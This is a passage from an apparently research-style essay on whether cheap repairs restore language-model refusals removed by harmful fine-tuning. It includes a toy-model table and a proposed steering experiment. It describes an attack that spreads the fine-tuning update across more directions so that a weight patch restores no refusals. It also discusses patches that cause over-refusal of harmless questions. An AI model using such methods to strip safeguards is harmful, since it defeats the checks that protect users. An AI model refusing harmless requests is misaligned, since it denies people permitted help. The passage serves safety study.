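The refusals suggest that some recognition survived. The gap between refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts was about 22 points before fine-tuning and 62 points after the linear merge. The merged model could no longer grade harm, but it had become better at refusing the right prompts. This result comes from one pair of skills in one model with 1 billion parameters, so it doesn't establish a general rule. Still, finer judgements about harm may not survive when a developer merges in a strong refuser.

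### Does a cheap repair have to be shallow?

A repair that takes one example or a few seconds can be more than superficial. Someone who has kept a copy of the fine-tuning update can subtract it in seconds and recover the aligned original exactly, with its safety as deep as it was before fine-tuning. The effort a repair takes depends on how simple the missing change is to describe, and a simple change can restore a great deal.

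Lee and colleagues also found that the same loss of refusals can be easy or impossible to repair with the same method. Their training-free patch, which deletes the two strongest directions from the fine-tuning update, brought refusals back to between 76% and 100% in four models after brief harmful fine-tuning of the attention weights. On Llama-3.1-8B, the patch restored 99% of the original refusals after three passes through the harmful data but only 35% after eight. When an attacker spread the update over more directions, the patch restored none. This attack had removed no more refusals than the ordinary one, so the repair failed because of how the damage was distributed in the weights.

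Repair from one example is evidence against complete erasure, since a model can't relearn a broad concept of harm from so little data. But it doesn't show whether the repair restored w, the link in the toy model, or only raised c.

### An experiment that would separate the two

The table applies the toy model to three requests. A model refuses if the score is at least 2.

| Model | w | c | Plain harmful (d = 1) | Disguised harmful (d = 0.6) | Alarming but harmless (d = 0.3) |
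|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned original | 4 | 0 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Weakened | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Link repaired | 4 | 0 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Small push towards refusal | 1 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Large push towards refusal | 1 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.1 |

The large push makes the model refuse harmless questions, which a test of over-refusal would catch. With the small push, the model passes both that test and the static test, but it answers the disguised request that the original model refused.

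A tester could measure w by changing the harm signal directly, using Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction. The tester would steer harmless requests along this direction by increasing amounts and record how quickly refusals rise in the original, weakened and patched models. Raising d by 0.5 adds 2 to the score if the patch has repaired the link, but only 0.5 if it has just pushed the model towards refusal. Reducing the signal in harmful requests should lower the score.

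The tester would need to recompute the direction in each model, because fine-tuning may have rotated it. They would also need to compare the effect of steering along it with that of steering along random directions of the same size. Asking the model whether each request could cause harm would check that the steering had changed its judgement. The studies of repairs that need little compute measured refusals and task scores instead.

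The likely result of some patches is clear from how they work. Adding a fixed refusal vector raises c without changing w, which fits Sheng and colleagues' finding that it made Llama refuse nearly all harmless questions that sound alarming. AlphaSteer's steering depends on the activation, so it acts more like a new link, though to whatever its matrix detects. Weight patches that return a model close to its aligned original should restore the old link. The outcome is hardest to predict for safety vectors such as RESTA's, because the unsafe copy used to make them may have lost the link, some of its recognition of harm, or only its tendency to start with an apology.
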